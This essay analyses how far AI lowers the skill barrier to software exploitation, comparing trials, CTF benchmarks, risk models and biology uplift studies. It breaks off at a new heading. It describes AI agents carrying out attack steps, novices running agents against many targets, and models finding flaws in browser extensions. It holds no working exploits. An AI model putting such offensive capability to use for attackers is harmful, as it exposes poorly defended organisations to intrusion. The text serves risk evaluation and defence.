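# AI and the skill barrier to software exploitation: why a broad subject may favour novices

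## Software exploitation as a skill, and how help from AI is measured

Software exploitation means using flaws in computer programs to make them do things their owners did not intend. Criminals do it to steal data, or to lock files and demand payment for unlocking them (ransomware). Intelligence services do it to spy, and security testers do it with the owner's permission to find the flaws before attackers do. For most of the history of computing, doing it well took years of study. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain code, write it and increasingly run it, so researchers and governments want to know how much of that study a person can now skip. One hypothesis is that the models help unskilled people more in broad subjects than in narrow ones. Software exploitation is a broad subject because success draws on many separate pieces of knowledge that vary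 from case to case. In a narrow subject, a few sources hold most of the knowledge a person needs.

### Flaws, patches and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines the term more broadly as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. These can result from programming mistakes, configuration choices, design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems, so a well-written program can still be vulnerable because of how someone set it up. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a correction that the software's maker releases to remove a vulnerability.

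Whether anyone already knows about the flaw matters a great deal. The entry *zero day attack* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls a flaw an "n-day" once it is public. By then a patch often exists, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it, and attackers can now read about the flaw that leaves the rest exposed. Several organisations keep public databases of flaws, arranged by software version, according to one of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability*.

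Exploiting an unknown flaw takes much more skill than exploiting a known one, because somebody has to find the flaw and then write an exploit with little to copy from. The description of a known flaw is public, and working code often is too, so the attacker is left with matching the flaw to a machine. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* also says that known flaws demand less precision, while the most capable groups discover unknown ones or buy them.

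Known flaws are useful to beginners because many organisations are slow to patch them. CyberScoop reported that the latest edition of a yearly study by the telecoms company Verizon covered more than 22,000 data breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in through vulnerabilities 31% of the time, up from 20% a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, down from 38%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon suggested that attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, though slower patching could also explain the rise. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from that country's cyber security centre, warns that AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which leaves defenders less time to patch.

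### What an expert knows

An attack usually takes more than one exploit. The attack chain is the series of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, condenses the 14 steps of a standard catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, into five phases. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then gains a foothold, perhaps with a stolen password or an exploit. The attacker then acquires more privileges and moves to other machines, and finally does whatever the attack was for, such as copying or encrypting files. The fifth phase, hiding from the defenders, can run alongside the others.

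An expert brings a lot of unglamorous knowledge to software exploitation. They know programming languages, because they may have to read an exploit and change it. They know how commands and permissions differ between operating systems, and they understand networks well enough to work out which machines can reach which others. There are also thousands of products to know about, each in many versions, and the tools for examining them.

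In reconnaissance, for example, Hamin and Scott note that widely available scanners already identify open ports (the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections), operating systems and software versions. Collecting this information is therefore largely automatic, and the expert's advantage lies in using it. An expert notices one outdated product, knows where to read about its flaws, and can judge whether a given exploit suits that version on that operating system. If the exploit fails, the expert has some idea why. A beginner with the same list can't tell which line matters. The next target runs different products, so much of what the beginner learned no longer applies.

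Some of the knowledge needed for software exploitation is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and find it hard to write down, such as a sense of when to abandon an approach. Other knowledge is specific to the target. Ersin Uzun, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems need deep knowledge of the particular operation, which AI tools alone may lack.

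### Ready-made tools before AI

Novices, people without security training, could attack computers long before language models existed. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The July 2026 Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* treats this boast as partly real and partly bravado, and contrasts L0pht with "script kiddies", who ran other people's tools without understanding computers or security. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

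Hughes, Collier and Thomas trace how this became an industry in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). In the 1990s, "skids" were something like apprentices, who used borrowed tools while they learned the craft. Then a market for attack tools developed. The tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help configuring them, and producers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tools and the help together as a service. Criminals now use specialists for different steps. One group sells access to systems it has already broken into, and another rents out networks of hijacked machines. Staff with almost no technical skill can run parts of the operation.

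Legitimate security work produced tools of the same kind. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists two that predate language models. Metasploit is a free framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Fuzzing tools feed a program large amounts of unusual input until it fails. Both are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. So are public collections of exploits, which defenders use to check their own systems but anyone can download.

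In all these cases, the experts had collated knowledge, which meant finding scattered pieces, putting them together and fitting them to the case at hand. Script kiddies got the result without doing this work, but a ready-made tool covers only the cases its author prepared for. If the target runs a different version, or the tool stops with an unfamiliar error, the user is stuck until somebody more skilled helps. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that script kiddies used to be unable to exploit even known vulnerabilities unless a better programmer had prepared the code.

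### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with AI, compared with the same person using other available resources. The comparison is the most important part of that definition, but much of the writing on the subject leaves it out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely organisations use the word. RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison. Because these uses measure such different things, their figures can't be added together.

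*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, covers models that anyone can download, but its central argument applies to any model. It argues for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows. To estimate this, an analyst has to specify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, show what the model adds, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. The paper reviewed seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. It found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for automated vulnerability detection, and rated the marginal risk there as low. That rating was reasonable for the models of early 2024 but is weak evidence about those of late 2026, though the method for estimating marginal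 risk has aged much better.

In the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan calls this the "Can I Google it?" benchmark. Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems. He accepts the benchmark and credits a Stanford paper with the same point about marginal harm. If a search takes five seconds and a model takes two, Ladish says, "That's basically no difference." This is true for a single fact, but an attack chain involves many look-ups, and the answer to one often decides what to ask next. A fair test therefore has to compare doing the whole task with AI to doing it without AI.

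*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design with three conditions. In the first, people work without AI but can use search engines, documentation and their other ordinary tools. In the second, people have AI. In the third, the AI works alone, which shows whether people in the second condition added anything to the model's output. The uplift is the difference in results between the first two conditions. A randomised trial assigns people to these groups by chance, so talent and motivation should balance out between them. The comparison becomes less reliable if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot or if the model changes during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both among the threats to such trials.

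Hamin and Scott ran a small version of the comparison in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, worked through online hacking games using either ChatGPT or Google Search. They concluded that the model could help novices produce working code and commands faster, but that novices were poorly equipped to notice when it was wrong. Four people are too few to estimate uplift, but the second conclusion is still useful because spotting a wrong answer takes some of the knowledge that beginners lack.

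### Chatbots, agents and practice targets

A chatbot answers questions while the person does the work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out steps itself and reacts to the results. Hughes and colleagues explain that a coding agent consists of a model and a surrounding program running in a loop. Developers train the model to produce short structured requests, such as an instruction to read or write a file, along with ordinary code. The program gives the model relevant files, finds the requests in the model's output and carries them out.

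For a beginner, chatbots and agents differ mainly in who deals with failure. With a chatbot, the beginner has to run the command, notice that something went wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer. With an agent, the error message goes straight back to the model. A trial of chatbots may therefore be very weak evidence about agents, even if both use the same model.

Researchers can't ethically let participants attack real companies, so they use practice targets. In a capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, solvers break into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden string. The string proves that they got in, which makes scoring easy. A cyber range is a simulated network where people can safely test a multi-step attack. It is closer to a real intrusion, in which getting into one machine may be only the first step. But Sperisen and colleagues point out that CTFs and current ranges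 consist of passive, vulnerable systems, and they call for tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Success on a practice target shows that a person can do the technical part of an attack when nobody is defending the system.

### Four measures of uplift

The most obvious measure is the success rate, the share of people who complete the task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is performance with AI and H is performance without it. If AI raises completions from 2 in 100 people to 10 in 100, U is 5. If it raises them from 40 to 48, U is only 1.2, although eight more people per hundred succeed in both cases, so it's worth reporting both the ratio and the difference. If people succeed only with AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right for a large trial,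 but with twenty people per group, one participant's lucky success can be enough to make U infinite.

Completion times are hard to interpret because only people who finish have one. If AI helps some weaker participants finish the task, they may well be slow, and their times would then raise the AI group's average even if the AI made every individual faster.

The number of people able to succeed is a separate matter. Hamin and Scott distinguish AI that improves existing, sophisticated attackers from AI that adds new ones. A small rise in the success rate across a very large population of beginners could add more attackers than a big improvement among a few experts. People who are able to attack may not intend to, but Ladish, in the interview with Filan, considers motives in this field fairly easy to predict, since ransomware is already a big industry.

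Another measure is the difficulty reached, meaning the hardest task, or the furthest step in an attack chain, that someone can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares AI systems with expert baselines, which indicates how far the systems have advanced but doesn't measure what a beginner can do with them. AI could help many beginners complete an easy challenge without helping them complete hard ones. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), RAND's trial for the same institute, reports completion, speed and difficulty separately.

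*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real effect, since overlooking a dangerous model may do far more harm than a false alarm. They keep 0.05 and ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. A large enough trial can meet both standards, but trials with human participants are slow and usually small. For a small trial that finds no significant uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues' rule is more useful, because the result is reassuring only if the data also rule out an effect large enough to worry about.

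## Why gathering scattered knowledge should help more in a broad subject

Some questions have their whole answer in one place. A person who wants to change the battery in a particular laptop needs the service manual, which a search engine finds in seconds. A language model can help by explaining the harder passages, but the person already had nearly all the information they needed.

Software exploitation is rarely like that. Most of the knowledge it requires is public but scattered across product documentation, vulnerability databases, forum threads, conference talks and accounts by people who solved similar problems. None of their authors had the attacker's particular target in mind.

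A search engine can fetch any of these pages, but only for someone who knows what to search for. A novice can't search for a class of flaw they have never heard of, and if they find ten pages that look relevant, they can't tell which two apply. With a model, the novice can describe what is on the screen in ordinary language. The model can then supply the technical term, pick out the knowledge that bears on the case and combine it into something to try. A task that draws on many separate pieces of knowledge needs much more of this collation than a task that draws on one, so if AI makes collation easy, novices should gain more in a broad subject than in a narrow one.

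Gathering scattered knowledge should help relatively more in a broad subject, but a novice with AI may still fail at most broad tasks. Some narrow subjects are very hard for reasons other than missing documents, such as laboratory work that depends on trained manual skill and tacit knowledge.

### Published versions of the argument

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), an essay by Thomas and Erin Ptacek, states the point about breadth most clearly. They write that before anyone tells a leading model about a target, it already encodes correlations across vast bodies of source code and every documented kind of bug. Human researchers had to learn how obscure components work, such as the code that draws fonts, because that knowledge helped them break into web browsers. They did this for valuable targets and mostly ignored the rest.

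Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, describes Thomas Ptacek as a long-respected vulnerability researcher and thinks he is right but leaves out something important. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, reduces the Ptaceks' explanation to built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. Of these, only built-in knowledge relates to the subject's breadth. Brute force would also help in a narrow subject if attempts take few resources and failures are visible.

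The Ptaceks' essay is about the search for unknown flaws, which used to be work for experts. The nearest equivalent for novices is the Schneier on Security essay, which calls modern AI systems "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. It applies this to poisoning and blowing up bridges as much as to hacking, so it doesn't distinguish broad subjects from narrow ones. The idea that AI should help novices more in a broad subject combines the Ptaceks' point about breadth with Schneier's point about unskilled people. This inference is reasonable but needs testing.

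*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) provides some evidence that a model can pick out what matters. People with little experience of network data performed significantly better at intrusion detection, a defensive task, when they worked with a model. The paper attributes the improvement to the model pointing out the relevant features and explaining them when needed.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices on machine-learning problems, is much less encouraging. It notes that models could give novices relevant advice, but that this often fails because novices can't ask good questions, filter the results or verify the answers. If that carries over to security, the model never gets the description it needs to select the right pieces of knowledge. Success is clearer in exploitation than in machine learning, since a CTF player either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. But the player gets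 that signal only at the end, and a mistake halfway through may look like progress.

### How many pieces of knowledge there are

Study guides for security professionals give a sense of how broad the subject is. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) merged three public guides into 345 "knowledge points" across seven areas, from operating systems and networks to cloud services and programming. Practitioners then sorted the points by the kind of mastery each one needs. They labelled 121 as factual, such as the status codes that web servers return, which a person only has to memorise. Another 136 are conceptual, such as how encrypted connections work, and 88 are procedural, which means they take hands-on practice, often with a specific tool.

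Wang and colleagues also gathered reference material for every point, totalling 8.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly the length of sixty novels. About three quarters of it concerned procedural knowledge.

No single attack needs all 345 points, which cover a whole profession, including a lot of defensive and administrative work. The study guides are free, so a novice can easily find out what experts learn. But a novice can't learn from a guide which dozen points matter for a particular machine, and the next machine will need a different dozen. This variation makes the subject broad in the relevant sense, much more than the number of points does.

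The same project tested how much of the list twelve models had learned, using 11,050 multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues moved the correct answer through all four positions, ran each version five times, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. GPT-4o did best with 85.42%. It scored about 95% on factual and conceptual questions but 82% on procedural ones. On 29 points on the list, no model reached 80%, and 24 of those were procedural, mostly involving specialised tools. Wang and colleagues think such tools appear too rarely in the training text.

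The newest of these models dates from January 2025, so the scores are out of date, but two findings are still useful. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 80.62%, below the 84.92% of the model it was built from, so more reasoning didn't make up for missing knowledge. And when Wang and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge and reran three older security benchmarks, models corrected up to 84% of the answers they had previously got wrong. That figure is the best case, but it suggests that many failures came from one missing piece of knowledge, as we would expect if the argument from breadth is right.

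### Knowing a technique and applying it

A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise the right answer among four, but an attacker has to think of the technique that fits their situation without a list of options.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a benchmark that separates these abilities. Ji and colleagues collected over 10,000 write-ups, the accounts that players publish after solving CTF challenges, and kept the 1,084 that met their standards. They used GPT-4 to extract up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each, then filtered the results with another model, which left 1,996 pieces. They count these as distinct, though extracting them one write-up at a time probably left some overlap.

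Each piece of knowledge had two questions with nearly the same wording, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. An open-ended answer counted as correct only if it would have worked without changes.

GPT-4o got 87.83% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 50.70% of the open ones. Five undergraduate CTF players, who each answered a sample, scored 63% and 33%. Guessing explains part of the drop, since random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. After a standard correction for guessing, GPT-4o recognised about 84% of the techniques and could produce 51%. The students recognised about 51% and could produce 33%, so both they and the model knew a lot that they couldn't apply.

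The type of challenge also mattered. GPT-4o did worst on web challenges, and Ji and colleagues suggest that this knowledge is harder to learn because it is distributed across many kinds of source. Yet the model's lead over the students was also widest there, at 48% to 12% on open questions. In the miscellaneous category the two were nearly level, at 56% and 52%. For advising a novice, that lead matters more than the model's own score. The students gave only 150 open answers across six categories, though, so this is a hint at best.

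Ji and colleagues point out that human players can't remember all these details either. They look things up in browsers, personal wikis and blogs while they play. An expert in a broad subject therefore also gathers scattered information, and has a much better idea than a novice of where to look.

Even the open questions overstated what models of the time could do. Earlier studies had found that models solved at most 30% of actual challenges, including fairly simple ones. When Ji and colleagues read the logs, they saw models pick the right technique and then fail because a tool was missing, an installation went wrong or the model couldn't correct its own code after an error. The team then built an agent that looked up relevant knowledge at two stages of a challenge and had better tools. On one set of 100 challenges, this raised the number solved from 39 to 73, a gain that combines the effects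 of the knowledge and the tools.

Models have since become much better at applying knowledge. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, reports an immense jump in their exploitation ability over the preceding three to four months. It says the models had learned from countless CTF write-ups, research papers and talks, and that agents now improve an exploit step by step, whereas the systems of 2025 mostly read code and wrote bug reports of very uneven quality.

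### A worked illustration

Suppose a task needs k separate pieces of knowledge, and a person obtains each one, in correct and usable form, with probability p. If the pieces are independent, the chance of obtaining all of them is p^k. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI raises a novice's p from 0.80 to 0.95 and an expert's from 0.97 to 0.99.

| Pieces needed (k) | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI |
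|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 54% | 82% |
| 60 | about 0% | 4.6% | 16% | 55% |

The ratio U is success with AI divided by success without it. For the novice, U is (0.95/0.80)^k, where k is the number of pieces, which gives 1.7 for three pieces, 31 for twenty and about 30,000 for sixty. For the expert, U is (0.99/0.97)^k, which gives 1.06, 1.5 and 3.4 for the same numbers of pieces. By this measure, the novice always gains more from AI than the expert, and the gap widens as the subject gets broader.

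Measured in percentage points, the novice's gain rises and then falls as the task gets longer. It is about 35 points with three pieces, peaks at about 50 with nine, and is back to about 35 with twenty. With sixty pieces it is under 5 points, because 95% per piece is far too low for so long a task. The expert gains 6, 27 and 39 points at the three lengths in the table, and gains more than the novice from 24 pieces upwards. The 30,000-fold ratio is so large mostly because the novice's original success rate was close to zero. The 4.6% success rate is a better measure of how many novices can now complete a sixty-piece task.

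The number k is how many pieces a person has to obtain separately, not how many facts are involved. If one manual contains sixty facts, anyone who finds it has all of them, so k is 1. A subject is narrow when its facts can be found together like this. Ready-made attack tools also reduce k, because somebody else has already collated some of the pieces.

Arithmetically, any rise in p produces a ratio that grows with k. The novice's ratio grows faster here because the chosen numbers assume that AI adds proportionally more to the novice's p, and whether it does is an empirical question. The size of the effect is also very sensitive to p. If the novice asks poor questions and AI only brings p to 0.85, success at twenty pieces is 3.9% instead of 36%. That is still about three times the rate without AI, but a much smaller problem for defenders.

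### Dependence, retries and steps that AI doesn't help

Pieces of knowledge aren't independent in practice, since a person who understands one networking command probably understands the next. Suppose that half of all novices are good at looking things up and have a 0.95 chance of getting each piece without AI, while the other half have a 0.65 chance. The average is still 0.80, but with twenty pieces, 18% of the whole group succeed without AI, compared with 1.2% if every novice had a 0.80 chance. If everybody has a 0.95 chance with AI, 36% succeed, which is twice the rate without AI rather than 31 times. The weaker half make all of the gain, going from almost zero to 36%, so a trial could find a modest average uplift even though AI made a large difference to half of its participants.

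Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can work even when the steps aren't independent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break an attack into steps and multiply conditional probabilities: the chance of the first step, then the chance of the second given success at the first, and so on. This gives the right answer however closely the steps depend on each other, as long as the attacker needs every one of them. However, someone has to estimate a separate probability for each step.

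Attackers often don't need every step, because there are several ways to do the same thing. Murray and colleagues distinguish cases where the attacker can try all the alternatives from cases where they have to choose one. If the attacker can try two independent routes, A and B, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The same formula describes a second attempt after a failure.

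Retries can reduce the uplift from AI or increase it. If everybody gets two independent tries at each piece, the novice's chance per piece is 0.96 without AI and 0.9975 with it. The chance of getting all twenty pieces right is then 44% without AI and 95% with it, a ratio of only about 2. But a second try helps only if the person notices that the first one failed and has another idea. If AI supplies both the diagnosis and the new idea, and the novice without AI gets stuck at the first failure, the chances are 1.2% and 95%, a ratio of over 80. The second case seems closer to a beginner's experience, at least with unfamiliar errors. Both cases are less realistic against a defended target, because somebody might notice any failed attempt.

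A step that AI doesn't help with limits the success rate of the whole task. Suppose a task contains one extra step that succeeds 10% of the time whatever tools the person has. Even a perfect model couldn't then raise the overall success rate above 10%. With twenty pieces of knowledge, the novice's success rate goes from 0.12% to 3.6%. The ratio is still 31, so an analyst who looked only at ratios would miss the extra step.

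### Looking for the bottlenecks

Researchers can investigate which steps are hard enough to act as ceilings. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) define a bottleneck as a stage where significant hurdles make progress difficult for the attacker and give defenders a better chance to step in. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types of attack chain, including phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic) and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

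Rodriguez and colleagues consider how much time, human effort and knowledge each stage of each chain requires of the attacker, and how hard the attack is to repeat on many targets. They describe the knowledge required as a barrier to entry for less sophisticated attackers. Their "cost collapse" argument is that the main danger of AI in this field is that it makes stages easy that used to be expensive, slow or out of reach.

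The arithmetic in the previous section explains the focus on hard stages. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the probability of overall success, but only a probability of 50% or less can double. Raising a step from 10% to 50% multiplies the overall probability by five, while raising one from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend that people who measure uplift concentrate on bottleneck tasks where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

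Rodriguez and colleagues then commissioned 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks and gave them to an agent running an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved both trivial challenges, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. By skill, it solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

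The model failed in two main ways. It often made small mistakes in commands, and these were more likely to ruin an attempt as the sequence got longer, which is the p^k effect applied to the model itself. It also fell back on generic strategies or tried slight variations of the same idea instead of fitting its knowledge to the case. Ji and colleagues had found the same weakness with their open questions.

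The 11% score for gathering information counts against the view that models are naturally good at collating it. However, these challenges tested an agent working alone, with a limit of 30 interactions, and part of the category was scanning networks, which is quite different from answering a beginner's questions. The model is also very old by the standards of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it couldn't significantly assist high-impact attacks. Their method for finding bottlenecks is still good, but the bottlenecks themselves will have changed.

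### Nine models of risk

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify whole attacks in a report led by the organisation SaferAI. The report sets out nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs sending phishing messages to the most capable states engaged in espionage. In each scenario, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. They calculate the chance that an attempt succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each step of the attack.

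The team first estimated these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then asked what each quantity would become if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two security benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for that scenario alone, so the team used a language model to simulate five experts for the other scenarios, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values.

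With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these declines partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to cause friction and gave ranges that were too narrow. The researchers found that neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more.

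If AI helps less skilled people more at broad tasks, we might expect such a pattern, but its absence is only weak evidence against the idea. The scenarios differ in target and method as well as in the attacker's skill, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of skill. Each step also combines many pieces of knowledge into one probability, which hides the breadth that matters here. The figures are also estimates, mostly produced by a language model. In the scenario with estimates from both the model and human experts, the experts expected far larger increases, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

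One comparison in the report holds more constant by looking at attackers of the same skill level who use ransomware against small and large companies. The number of attackers targeting small companies rose with AI, as did their successes, while the figures for large companies rose only a little. In these estimates, AI brings more attacks on easier targets but does little to help the same attackers against harder ones.

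### Many small targets

Software exploitation is also broad in its targets. A huge number of programs are in use, and experts have closely examined only a small share of them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains why attackers have mostly left the rest alone. An attacker can go deep, putting great effort into one valuable victim such as a bank, or go wide, using one generic attack on millions of people, but doing both takes too much human labour.

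They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so the small program is rarely worth attacking. Honest researchers also tend to skip it, because finding its flaws earns little recognition and usually no reward. This leaves a "long tail" of poorly protected, little-used software that hardly anybody attacks.

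AI could change this by cutting the cost of finding flaws. Suppose an attacker can reach 2,000 users and make $1 from each. If the exploit costs $5,000 to develop, the attacker loses $3,000. If it costs $500, they make $1,500. This can work with simple flaws and a model no better than a human expert, as long as the model is cheap enough to run on software that experts don't bother to examine.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, read the code and reported possible vulnerabilities in 54 cases. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per serious one. The researchers still considered this too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker. They wrote to the developers, and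 only one replied.

The attacker in their paper is a capable criminal group. That skill matters because 35 of the model's 54 reports in the experiment were false alarms. A skilled person could pick out the 19 real flaws, but a novice would have had no idea which reports to believe. The model of the time couldn't check its own reports by developing working exploits, so experts still had to do this expensive part of the work. Carlini and colleagues expected later models to take over the checking and bring its cost close to zero. The economics would then apply to novices too.

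Having many targets also makes up for a low success rate. In the illustration, a novice with AI completes a sixty-piece task 4.6% of the time. Over 50 unrelated targets, the chance of at least one success is about 91% with AI and below 0.01% without it. This calculation errs on the high side because it assumes that failures are independent, whereas a novice who lacks one essential skill may fail on all 50 targets for the same reason.

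Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes a similar real case. The consultancy NorForge studied criminals with almost no technical ability who had set an AI agent to work on many targets. About 90% of the attacks failed, and each success cost roughly $50. Sanabria attributes the successes to the number of organisations that still make basic security mistakes, and argues that there have long been more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. In a 2016 case, two criminals obtained over 100,000 working sets of stolen login details but had used only two of them by the time they were arrested. With a 90% failure rate, most novices would fail to get into one particular company, but the rate matters much less to a novice who will accept any victim.

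## What trials on biological hazards show about narrower subjects

Biological hazards are the usual contrast to software exploitation. People who draw this contrast tend to treat a dangerous biological procedure as a narrow task, because a handful of published papers may describe most of it. They expect AI to add less there, since a determined novice could find the papers without it and would still have to do the work by hand. Two trials published in 2026 compared novices who had leading models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. One found a large gain and the other found hardly any.

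### Biology questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran their trial entirely on computers ("in silico"). Fifty-seven biology novices worked on eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. People without models could search the web with AI summaries turned off. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

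Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so the ratio U is about 3.5. This is a big gain, but the novices with models still got most answers wrong.

For four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison favours the novices.

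Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, a pattern that also appears with agents in cybersecurity tasks. On one test of laboratory knowledge, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Most participants with models (83%) tried to check what the models told them, but participants weren't very good at judging the answers. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A model can provide the knowledge a novice lacks, but the novice may still reject a good answer or accept a bad one.

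Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found some of the test's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. I wouldn't put much weight on the result for that reason.

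In their written comments, about 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure includes everyone who didn't mention safeguards.

### The task that came with a reference paper

Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, Long-Form Virology, was a long task in six parts. Before starting, every participant had up to two hours to study the published paper that describes the method behind the task. The group without models scored 58.2% on average and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

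Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper changed the task from searching the literature to interpreting one document. Scale AI, where several of them worked, gives the same explanation in its summary. A participant working without models similarly said that a model seemed less necessary here than in tasks that needed a lot of searching and summarising.

If this explanation is right, it is direct evidence about collation, because people who have the key paper have much less collating to do and a model has less to add. In the p^k illustration, the paper reduces k for everyone, so people without models should catch up.

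The same group of programmers also did three other coding tasks, apparently without a paper of this kind. Models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8% on one and helped significantly on another, while nobody scored on the third. So the type of participant probably doesn't explain the lack of uplift on Long-Form Virology.

One benchmark is still weak evidence. Only about 15 people did the task, seven or eight in each group. Nobody did the same task without the paper, so something else about the task may have removed the advantage. The average also combines mixed results, since people with models did better on one part and worse on three others.

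The researchers also gave the paper to the participants but not to the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. Some participants may have followed a model's general advice when the paper contained the answer. The instructions to participants left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the final part. This mistake affected both groups, so it matters mainly for comparisons with models working alone.

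### Eight weeks in a laboratory

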